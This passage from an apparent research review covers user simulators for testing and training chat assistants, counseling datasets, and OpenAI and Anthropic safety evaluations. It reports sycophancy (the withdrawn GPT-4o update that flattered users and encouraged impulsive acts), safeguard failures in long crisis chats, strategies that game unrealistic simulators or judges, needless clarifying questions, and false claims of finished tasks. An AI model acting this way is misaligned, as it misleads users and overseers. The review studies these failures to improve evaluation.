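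After each task, participants went back through the conversation and marked how they had felt at each turn. With the bad recommender, they reported frustration at a rate of 16% and satisfaction at a rate of 23%. With the good one, the rates were 6% for frustration and 38% for satisfaction.

A developer who builds a simulator from conversations with a current assistant will use it to test a new one, so the simulator has to react to the new assistant as people would. Meshi and colleagues could test this because, unlike an ordinary log, their data included people's conversations with both the good recommender and the bad one. They built simulators only from conversations with the good recommender, had them talk to the bad one, and compared their behavior with that of people who had used it. They call this counterfactual validation.

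The researchers compared three simulators, all based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which told it that its emotions would probably become more negative if it made no progress and that it could leave if annoyed. The second also received the three most similar human conversations as examples at each turn. They fine-tuned the third on what human shoppers had written.

The table gives the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two groups' cumulative shares. For example, if 60% of real users but 10% of simulated users stop within three turns, the statistic is at least 0.5. It is 0 when the two groups have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap.

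| Behavior with the bad recommender | Prompt only | With examples of good service | Fine-tuned on good service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Number of words | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Stating preferences | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Criticizing a product | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Accepting a product | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting a product | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
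| Greetings and thanks | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

The prompted simulator was furthest from people on most measures. Most human conversations ended within three turns, so the prompted simulator presumably kept going long after a person would have given up. The other two simulators adapted better, even though they had no examples of bad service. According to a model that rated the transcripts, they became more frustrated, asked more questions and accepted fewer products, as people did. The fine-tuned simulator was closer to people than the prompted one on nine of the 11 measures in the full comparison.

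Luck in a single training run may explain part of this success. Another fine-tuned simulator, whose training data included conversations with the bad recommender, should have matched people's reactions to it at least as well, but it did worse on eight of the 11 measures.

None of the simulators passed for human. A classifier trained to distinguish them from people gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A much simpler classifier that used only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

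Participants' frustration was also hard to detect from the text of their conversations. Meshi and colleagues compared participants' own reports with ratings by a language model and by people who only read the conversations. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put cases in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. For frustration, tau with participants' reports was 0.17 for the model and 0.12 for the human readers. The model and the readers agreed with each other much more, at 0.49. The published statistics imply that only about 2% of people's conversations with the bad recommender contained general negative feedback, and that the fine-tuned simulator gave none.

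A simulator trained on transcripts can therefore learn only the frustration that people put into words. The shoppers' annoyance was real, but a bad recommendation had no consequences for them, and someone who needs shoes by Saturday might react more strongly. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) describes a follow-up dataset that again used paid participants who pretended to shop for themselves.

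### Model-written clients and people seeking support

Developers train and test emotional-support models on model-written counseling conversations because real transcripts are private. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten counseling datasets, including some the researchers generated. They used a language model to label the emotion in each message, then used the labels to track whether and when clients felt better.

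Their human reference was ESConv, a set of 1,300 support chats. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021) reports that both the help-seekers and the supporters were crowdworkers. Help-seekers filled in a survey about their problems and emotions before chatting, and supporters had to pass an exam. The help-seekers' problems were probably real, but they discussed them as part of a paid task.

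The table lists some of the datasets. The third column shows how often a client's mood changed between positive, neutral and negative from one message to the next.

| Dataset | Conversations that end positively | Changes of mood between messages | Conversations with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (people on both sides) | 67.3% | 39% | 0.8% |
| PsyDial (real counselors' words, model-written clients) | 56.9% | 34% | 0.6% |
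| Two models talking, no set topic or length | 7.2% | 6% | 56.9% |
| PsychEval (written from clinical cases) | 48.0% | 51% | 0.0% |
| CACTUS (written from intake forms and treatment plans) | 78.2% | 21% | 4.0% |
| SimPsyDial (two models, based on real requests for help) | 84.2% | 33% | 1.5% |
| PsyChain (several models working together) | 88.2% | 22% | 0.3% |

Model-written clients differ from real people in opposite ways in different datasets, and much of this comes from the instructions given to the models. PsychEval's prompts asked for resistance and uneven emotions, and its clients' moods changed more often than real people's. CACTUS steered each conversation toward a healthier thought chosen in advance, and most of its clients ended up feeling better.

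In AnnoMI, a set of counseling demonstrations performed by professionals, only 27.7% of conversations ended positively. A gap between ESConv and a model-written therapy session may therefore be partly due to the difference between supportive chat and therapy.

The model-written datasets differed from ESConv more consistently in how clients responded to counselors. Gong and colleagues measured this with conditional mutual information:

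I(X; Y′ | Y)

Here Y is the client's current level of distress (low, medium or high), X is the counselor's emotion or type of reply, and Y′ is the client's level in the next message. The result is zero if knowing X doesn't help predict Y′ once Y is known. Clients may improve on a schedule, whatever the counselor does. To remove that effect, the researchers shuffled counselor replies among moments with the same client distress in the same fifth of the conversation, then subtracted the information X still gave about Y′.

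For types of reply, the result was 0.039 bits in ESConv and 0.007 bits in conversations that GPT-4o wrote. For the counselor's emotion, the results were 0.019 and 0.001 bits, respectively. Even the figures for ESConv, whose conversations are human, are small, since it takes 1.58 bits to specify one of three equally likely levels. But all eight datasets written entirely by models scored below ESConv on emotion, and six of them scored below it on types of reply.

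Better instructions fixed only part of the problem. When Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o how recovery should unfold, its clients first felt better 38% of the way through the conversation instead of 26%, but in ESConv this happened at 56%. Telling it to make clients respond to the counselor barely helped. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't do much better, each closing less than 15% of the gap in responsiveness.

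### Too mild, too explicit or too quickly resolved

Other comparisons also find that staged distress tends to resolve too soon. *Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 videos of cognitive behavioral therapy with model-written CACTUS dialogues about the same kinds of problem, scoring the emotional associations of clients' words on scales from −1 to 1. The model-written clients used more intense language, averaging −0.03 for intensity, compared with −0.10 for the clients in the videos. They also returned to their usual level about 21% faster after a swing in how pleasant their words were. But the researchers found the videos partly by searching for "CBT role play", so some of the clients in them were probably acting.

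In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026), student counselors practiced with fellow students or with Mixtral, an older open model, playing clients from the same case studies. Human role-players used 59% of their sentences to explain and clarify the problem, compared with 45% for the model. The model used more of its sentences for solutions (18% compared with 11%) and for closing formalities. Neither kind of client was in real distress, so this difference comes from the model rather than from acting in general.

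Experts more often complain that simulated clients are too easy. Experts in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) found that simulated Japanese-speaking clients showed little resistance, ambivalence or negative feeling and often accepted suggestions without qualification. Participants in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) also wanted more resistance, and experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) found a simulated client too agreeable and grammatically polished.

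But a simulator can also resist too much. Some trainees in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) practiced with simulated patients who kept refusing help. One described a patient as stuck "in a loop" and said most real people just lie. *PatientAct* (2026) suggests that earlier simulators express suitable emotions reasonably well, and the larger problem is how they share information and push back.

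Staged distress can be both too explicit and too mild. A simulated client can name a fear in every message and still accept the first suggestion. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, the most common emotions were self-doubt, fear and anxiety among model-written clients, and neutrality, gratitude and hope among people. No single correction, such as telling simulators to be sadder, would fix all the datasets.

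*How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 200 therapy sessions with real patients to 200 sessions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The therapy was for post-traumatic stress disorder, and patients repeatedly recount what happened to them. Turns averaged 69 words in the real sessions and 23 in the synthetic ones. The average also varied far more between real sessions (standard deviation 26.6 words) than between synthetic ones (1.7).

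BN and colleagues also tested whether the synthetic sessions differed from real ones in emotional engagement and intensity. The tests gave very small p-values, which are evidence of a difference, but BN and colleagues interpreted them as showing a match. The published results don't give the direction of the difference.

Simulators can express more varied distress if they are trained on messages from people who weren't writing for a study. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) describes a simulator trained on 11,066 support conversations from Reddit, including blunt and aggressive messages. But people who post in public differ from those who confide in an assistant, as some WildChat users did about loneliness and family trouble.

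### Rare and long conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges than in long ones, after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. In an example from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

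That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how common such conversations were. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. The third column is the product of the two figures.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
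|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row. The message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts. If ChatGPT responded badly to one in a hundred of the people in the second row, that would be 12,000 people a week.

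Ten thousand randomly chosen messages would contain about five with signs of suicidal thoughts and one with signs of psychosis or mania, so a test built from a random sample would almost entirely miss them. Searching a larger log with a classifier is also difficult. If a classifier caught 99% of the messages that show psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, then in a million messages it would find 99 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change considerably for this reason.

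Developers can stage rare conversations, but it is hard to make them long and gradual. A paid role-player can't spend weeks becoming attached to an assistant. A script can't respond to what the assistant says, even though the assistant may be part of why the person gets worse. Simulated users can respond, but if the replies affect their distress as little as they do in the counseling datasets, these conversations won't show an assistant slowly doing harm.

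Writers may also make the danger too obvious. OpenAI's August statement describes someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock because they are invincible. This person is in danger but expresses no distress. Someone asked to write a message from a user in crisis would probably write something sadder.

### How OpenAI tested its changes

OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, in October 2025 to handle these conversations better. It tested the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the three areas and used automated graders to check the answers against its guidelines. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI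 separately estimated how much failures had fallen in real traffic.

| Area | Acceptable answers, August model | Acceptable answers, October model | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

The tests correctly showed that the model had improved, but in two of the three areas they showed a larger improvement than real traffic did. Choosing cases that earlier models had failed probably contributed, because those same models would have passed some of them on a second attempt.

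Clinicians also found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgments, so an automated grader's score of 97% doesn't necessarily mean any given clinician would be satisfied with 97% of the answers. For long conversations, OpenAI wrote a separate set of hard cases based on real situations and estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable.

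Results that Anthropic published in late 2025 show how much short staged tests can miss. The company tested its Claude models on single synthetic messages that clearly indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm, on staged multi-turn conversations, and on real conversations that users had submitted through a feedback button. In the last test, the new model had to continue a conversation that an older Claude model had started and sometimes handled badly.

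| Appropriate responses | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single synthetic messages | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Staged conversations | 56% | 86% |
| Continued real conversations | 36% | 91% |

The two models seem almost equally safe on single messages but differ greatly on the longer tests, although the last of these measures recovery from an earlier model's mistakes rather than how often a new conversation goes wrong.

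Staged and real conversations gave conflicting results on sycophancy. When another Claude model played the user, Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower than Opus 4.1 on flattery and on encouraging delusions. When Opus 4.5 continued real conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10% of the time, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasized pushback, which users can find excessive. Anthropic didn't select only conversations with bad answers, so failing to change course wasn't necessarily a failure.

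### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI had an earlier problem with sycophancy in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

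OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing the model. Tests on stored requests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. The company then gave the model to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

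Real users' ratings also contributed. The update had added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also said that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers. Someone angry at a friend may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes their side.

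The live trial had real requests from people with needs of their own, but it still missed the problem. Its measures mostly captured whether people liked an answer at the time, not whether it was good for them later. Real conversations would have avoided the artificial emotions of staged ones, but OpenAI would still have needed a better way to judge the answers.

The stored tests had also fallen behind what people used ChatGPT for. OpenAI wrote that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when users' ratings were good. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models.

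## Assistants trained against simulated users

An unrealistic simulated user misleads developers when they use it to test an assistant, and it changes the assistant's behavior when they use it for training. Reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well with the simulated user, including behavior that works only because the simulator replies in ways that people don't. But even a crude simulator might teach an assistant something useful, such as asking what someone wants before starting work. Engineers faced the problem of unrealistic simulators long before today's language models, when they began training telephone dialogue systems by trial and error.

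### The agenda-based simulator

A system that learns by trial and error needs thousands of conversations, but people can't have those conversations until the system works. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) avoided this problem by using a simulated user that needs no recorded data. It communicates in dialogue acts, short codes for what a message does, such as "inform: drinks = beer".

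The simulated user has a goal and an agenda. The goal lists what the user requires, such as a bar in the town center that serves beer, and what they want to find out, such as its name, address and phone number. The agenda is a stack of acts, with the next ones to use at the top. At the start, the program turns each requirement into an act that informs the system and each question into an act that requests something, and puts a goodbye at the bottom. On each turn, the simulator takes one or more acts off the top to form the user's message. It then adds a new act to the top for each item in the system's reply, following rules and probabilities that the researchers set by hand. The program also deletes duplicates and questions the system has already answered.

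In the researchers' example, the simulator first pops two acts and asks for a bar serving beer. The system mishears, offers a wine bar and asks about the price range. The mistake pushes a correction onto the stack, and the question pushes "price = cheap", which wasn't among the original requirements. Because the correction is on top, the user repeats the request for beer before giving the price. The system checks that it now has the right drink, which pushes a "yes". The simulator pops the "yes", the price and the location together, so the user confirms the drink and asks for something cheap in the town center. When the system names a bar and its address, the program deletes the requests for both. Only the request for the phone number and the goodbye remain, and the user completes them in the next two turns.

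These rules never make the simulated user lose patience or hang up early. A system trained on 60,000 simulated conversations still found a suitable venue in 145 of 160 conversations (90.6%) with 40 recruited testers, despite a word error rate of 29.8%. Members of the public might have had less success, as they did with a later system from the same university on the Pittsburgh bus information line.

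### Testing a strategy on unfamiliar users

Researchers often tested a learned strategy only on the simulator that had trained it. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues showed experimentally how misleading this can be. They built three user models from 697 recorded travel-booking conversations. The Bigram model chooses the user's next act based only on the system's last one. The Levin model limits these choices to plausible pairs, and the Pietquin model adds a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

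The researchers trained a flight-booking strategy against each user model for 100,000 conversations. A strategy earned 25 points for each of four trip details it obtained and another 25 for each one it confirmed, and lost a point for every action it took. The strategy trained against the Bigram model scored 129.9 with that model, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system in the recordings, but it scored 62.9 with the Pietquin model. The strategies trained against the Levin and Pietquin models did about as well on the Bigram model as the Bigram strategy did.

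The Bigram strategy often just repeated a detail and waited for the user to respond. The Bigram model replied often enough for this to work, but the other two user models usually added nothing, so the system wasted turns waiting.

All three strategies also opened by asking for all four details at once. The hand-written systems asked for between 24% and 43% of the missing details at a time, presumably because their designers knew that people struggle with several questions at once. None of the simulated users had this difficulty, so testing a strategy on a second simulator could not reveal the problem.

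Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, built six simulators of someone looking for a restaurant and trained one system against each. Three simulators followed an agenda, and three had learned what to do from recorded conversations. The simulators also differed in whether they filled in templates, reused recorded sentences or generated new ones. Ten volunteers read simulated conversations and rated the simulators, and 100 crowdworkers tried each trained system on an assigned task.

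| Simulator used for training | Readers' rating of the simulator | System's success with that simulator | Average success with all six simulators | Tasks solved for crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, recorded sentences | 3.74 | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 3.36 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
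| Learned, recorded sentences | 4.01 | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Learned, generated sentences | 2.64 | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

The two systems that did best with crowdworkers were trained with simulators that readers had ranked fourth and fifth out of six. A system's success with its own simulator was also a poor predictor of its success with people. The average across all six simulators ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the crowdworkers did, but it greatly underestimated those trained with learned simulators.

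Shi and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the learned simulators to how rarely these simulators asked whether anything else was on offer, which gave their systems little practice with a question that people ask. They also attribute the success of the recorded sentences to their varied wording. This explanation is less convincing because the agenda-based simulator with generated sentences had the smallest vocabulary, and its system did just as well.

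Simulated users that copy real users' proportions can also leave an assistant with little practice in some situations. In *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, Ai, Tetreault and Litman trained a physics tutor to choose feedback that would make students more certain of their answers. One simulated student gave each combination of right or wrong and certain or uncertain answers as often as 26 real students had. Another gave every combination equally often. In one version of the experiment, the tutor trained with equal proportions reached the target in 390 of 500 test conversations, compared with 222 for the tutor trained with realistic ones. About a quarter of the possible situations never occurred in the real data, so the tutor seldom encountered them when training with the realistic student. The advantage disappeared when the goal was set and scored differently,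 and the tests used the realistic simulated student rather than people.

### CollabLLM

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback scores one answer at a time, which discourages questions. A question leaves the user with nothing yet, even if it leads to a better result two turns later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore scored each answer by what might happen next. They had GPT-4o-mini play a user with a hidden goal, g, and simulated several continuations of the conversation after each candidate answer, m. The score is

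MR(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + continuation | g)]

where E is the average over the simulated continuations. R combines success at the task with a model judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length.

In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model guesses at the details and adds steps the user didn't ask for. The trained model asks about the details first. A judge that rates only the immediate answer prefers the guess, but the question gets the higher score when the scoring extends two turns ahead.

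The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in this way and compared it with the original model, with and without a prompt to ask questions. With simulated users, the best version solved 33 of 200 math problems, while the prompted original solved 25. Across math, coding and document editing, the average relative improvement was 18.5%, but from a low starting point.

In the more important test, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Participants using CollabLLM reported 17.6% higher satisfaction than those using the original model and took 10.4% less time. They also took 15.6% less time than those using the prompted original, which often asked unnecessary questions. The original model's ratings fell as conversations went on, while CollabLLM's rose. Training with the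 simulator had made the assistant more helpful to real people, though they were writing on topics from a list.

Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information. A test on questions about short texts suggests that this was part of a broader tendency to ask for clarification. CollabLLM did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. It had become somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart and much more likely to ask in general.

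Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same side effect in a model with 501 billion parameters. In some training tasks, such as customer service, a simulated user held back information that the model had to ask for. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection AI added penalties for needless follow-up questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering. It reports that these penalties reduced the problem but doesn't say by how much.

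### Changing only the simulator

CollabLLM used one simulator, so it can't show whether a more realistic one would have produced a better assistant. In a study published in May 2026, Suh and colleagues kept the starting assistant, the judges and the training method the same and changed only the simulator. The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and a larger model from the same family played the user in four ways:

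- with only a prompt and a summary of what a WildChat user had wanted;
- with a real WildChat user's opening message, after which the model took over;
- with a prompt that included a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user;
- after fine-tuning on WildChat users' messages, much as the developers of UserLM-8b had done.

Two model judges scored each simulated conversation, and the assistants learned from the average score. The researchers then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult WildChat conversations kept out of training. Each conversation has a checklist of what a good answer should contain.

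| Simulator used for training | Checklist items met | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, people judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | | |
| Prompt only | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% | |
| Persona | 57.7% | 61.3% | |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

More realistic simulators produced better assistants. Adding just a real opening message to the simplest simulator closed more than a third of the gap between it and the fine-tuned one. A larger simulator helped only if it had been trained on data from real users. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the checklist score from 61.5% to 64.8%, while using a newer and larger role-playing model made no significant difference.

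The human study is better evidence than WildBench, where the fine-tuned simulator had an advantage because both came from WildChat. In the study, 283 recruited people worked on writing tasks for at least five turns, each time choosing between two assistants' answers shown side by side. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with only a prompted simulator 57.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 53.4% to 61.1%). They had no clear preference between the assistant trained with the prompted simulator and the untrained one. The study didn't include the assistants trained with real opening messages or personas, so people might have noticed some benefit from those.

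On WildBench, the choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing, role-play and editing. It made no significant difference for math or coding, where an answer's quality depends more on whether the model can solve the problem.

Suh and colleagues also ran the kind of cross-test that dialogue researchers had used in 2005. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100.

| Simulator used for testing | Untrained assistant | Trained with prompted simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
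|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later WildChat users | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

With the prompted simulator, the two trained assistants seem equally good. With the fine-tuned simulators, their scores differ by nearly 10 points, and in a similar comparison the gap grew as conversations got longer. But the cross-test still overstated the improvement. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator gained 12 points with both unfamiliar simulators, while people found it no better than before. The same judges apparently scored both the training and this test, so the assistant may have learned to satisfy them as well as the simulator.

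CollabLLM also used a prompted simulator, yet its participants noticed an improvement. The difference may come from the reward, because Wu and colleagues explicitly rewarded interaction and task success. It may also come from the human tests. CollabLLM's participants rated whole sessions, which a clarifying question can improve, but the same question can lose to a finished draft when people compare two answers side by side. Neither study varied both the simulator and the reward, so it is hard to say which explanation is right.

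### Learning from real follow-up messages

Developers can also train assistants without a simulator, using what real users wrote after getting an answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat. In 26.5% of all user messages, the user tried again with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

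The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B revise its answers using this feedback, then trained it to prefer the revised answers to the originals. In a test with ten people who each judged 50 turns, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 72.6% of the time. The judges had not written the requests themselves, so the test didn't directly measure whether users would be more satisfied. Training on messages from 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

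However, the feedback didn't always match the answers. To avoid training on OpenAI's output, Jin and colleagues had replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so a complaint that ChatGPT's answer was too short might follow a long answer from Llama. This mismatch is another reason to filter the data. On a test based on WildChat users, the method gained 2.5 percentage points without a filter that removed poor requests and revisions, and 23.4 points with it.

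Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message without generating a new answer. They calculate how likely the model is to write each token of the answer, and then calculate it again with the user's next message included as a hint. The training signal for token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

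where x is the conversation so far, o is the follow-up message and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer up to that point. If someone asks for a more formal email, the hint might reduce the probability of "Hey" from 20% to 2%. The signal is then ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely next time. If the user has moved on to an unrelated question, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

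The gains were modest. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on about 14,000 conversations, taken either from a subset of WildChat with a lot of feedback or at random from all of WildChat.

| Test | Before training | Feedback-rich conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
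| Arena Hard v2, math and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

Real follow-up messages are also a noisy source of feedback. In a sample of 10,000 WildChat exchanges, *WildReward* (2026) found that about 82% of follow-ups contained no explicit feedback and 17% contained negative feedback. Figures from Jin and colleagues imply that about 38% of follow-ups contain feedback, so the share depends heavily on what counts. Users who give up after a bad answer send no follow-up.

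Training on some of the feedback would make an assistant worse. *WildReward* gives the example of a user who complains when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the model toward unsafe behavior. In a test with simulated users who had fixed tastes, the method adapted strongly after 50 exchanges, so a hostile user might quickly change a personalized assistant. The GPT-4o update that rewarded thumbs-up ratings had already shown that feedback from well-meaning users can encourage flattery.

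Privacy is another obstacle. A company that trained on its customers' messages would have to handle the kind of private material that people pasted into WildChat, on a much larger scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance but leave the details open. Fine-tuning a simulator on real users doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to collect those users' messages first.

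### When an imperfect partner is good enough

Asking questions is the clearest example of how the same training can teach an assistant a useful skill and a bad habit. People often leave out information, so an assistant benefits from practicing with a simulator that does the same. But a typical simulator has an answer ready and shows no annoyance at being asked, so the assistant gets no practice in judging when a question isn't worth the user's time. CollabLLM's length penalty only partly made up for this, and Reflection AI had to account for the burden of needless questions separately.

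A crude simulator is safer when success doesn't depend on how the simulated user feels about the conversation. The assistant trained with the agenda-based simulator had to find a venue that met fixed requirements, so politeness couldn't make up for a wrong venue. Jin and colleagues also used simple simulated users for math, where they had no public log of real conversations. These users only pointed out which step of a solution was wrong, based on errors that human annotators had identified. Training on the resulting corrections raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

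An objective measure of success isn't enough if the assistant can succeed by relying on reactions that people don't have. An assistant using the Bigram strategy had to obtain and confirm real trip details, but it relied on a simulated user that would respond to almost anything. The simulated user therefore has to be realistic in the situations that training leads to, and show the behavior that matters for the task. It doesn't have to sound like a person in every sentence, as the restaurant experiment showed.

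All the human tests of these simulator-trained assistants used recruited people, most of whom worked on assigned tasks or topics. These people may tolerate extra questions that someone in a hurry would not. The case for training with imperfect simulators is therefore stronger for skills such as finding out what a person needs than for knowing when to stop asking questions.

Training also changes the conversations that the simulator has to handle. A simulator fine-tuned on WildChat has learned how people responded to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the assistant may begin to write answers unlike any in that log. Suh and colleagues suggest updating the simulator as the assistant changes, or starting from real conversations and simulating only a few more turns, so that the simulator has less room to drift from what people do.

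## Replaying real conversations before a model is released

OpenAI has a method, called deployment simulation, for testing new models without simulated users. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes an answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI researchers published in June 2026, describes the method and compares its forecasts with what the models did after release.

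### How the replay works

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. The researchers randomly select user turns from GPT-5.2 conversations, cut off each conversation right after the selected turn, and have GPT-5.4 write the next answer. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet. For each kind already tracked, a grader (another model with fixed instructions) labels every answer, and the share it flags is the forecast of the rate after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, the same graders label its answers to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

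The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hateful or sexual material, and nine were misaligned actions, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that users don't want to keep.

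The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strongest evidence, though the researchers did not finish them before the release. They registered a first version in March, improved the method after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts in April before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a pre-release test for nine of the kinds of disallowed content. The test uses challenging prompts, which are requests from real ChatGPT users that earlier models had answered badly. The table covers all three launches and shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of content would become more or less common.

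| Change in the real rate | Cases | Replay correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Replay predicted large changes much better than challenging prompts did, but neither method did much better than chance on small ones. Challenging prompts missed six large changes, three of which concerned extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Extremist content is also so rare in real traffic that a few answers can multiply its rate. Excluding extremism, replay got nine out of ten large changes right and challenging prompts got seven.

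Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior and three launches, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

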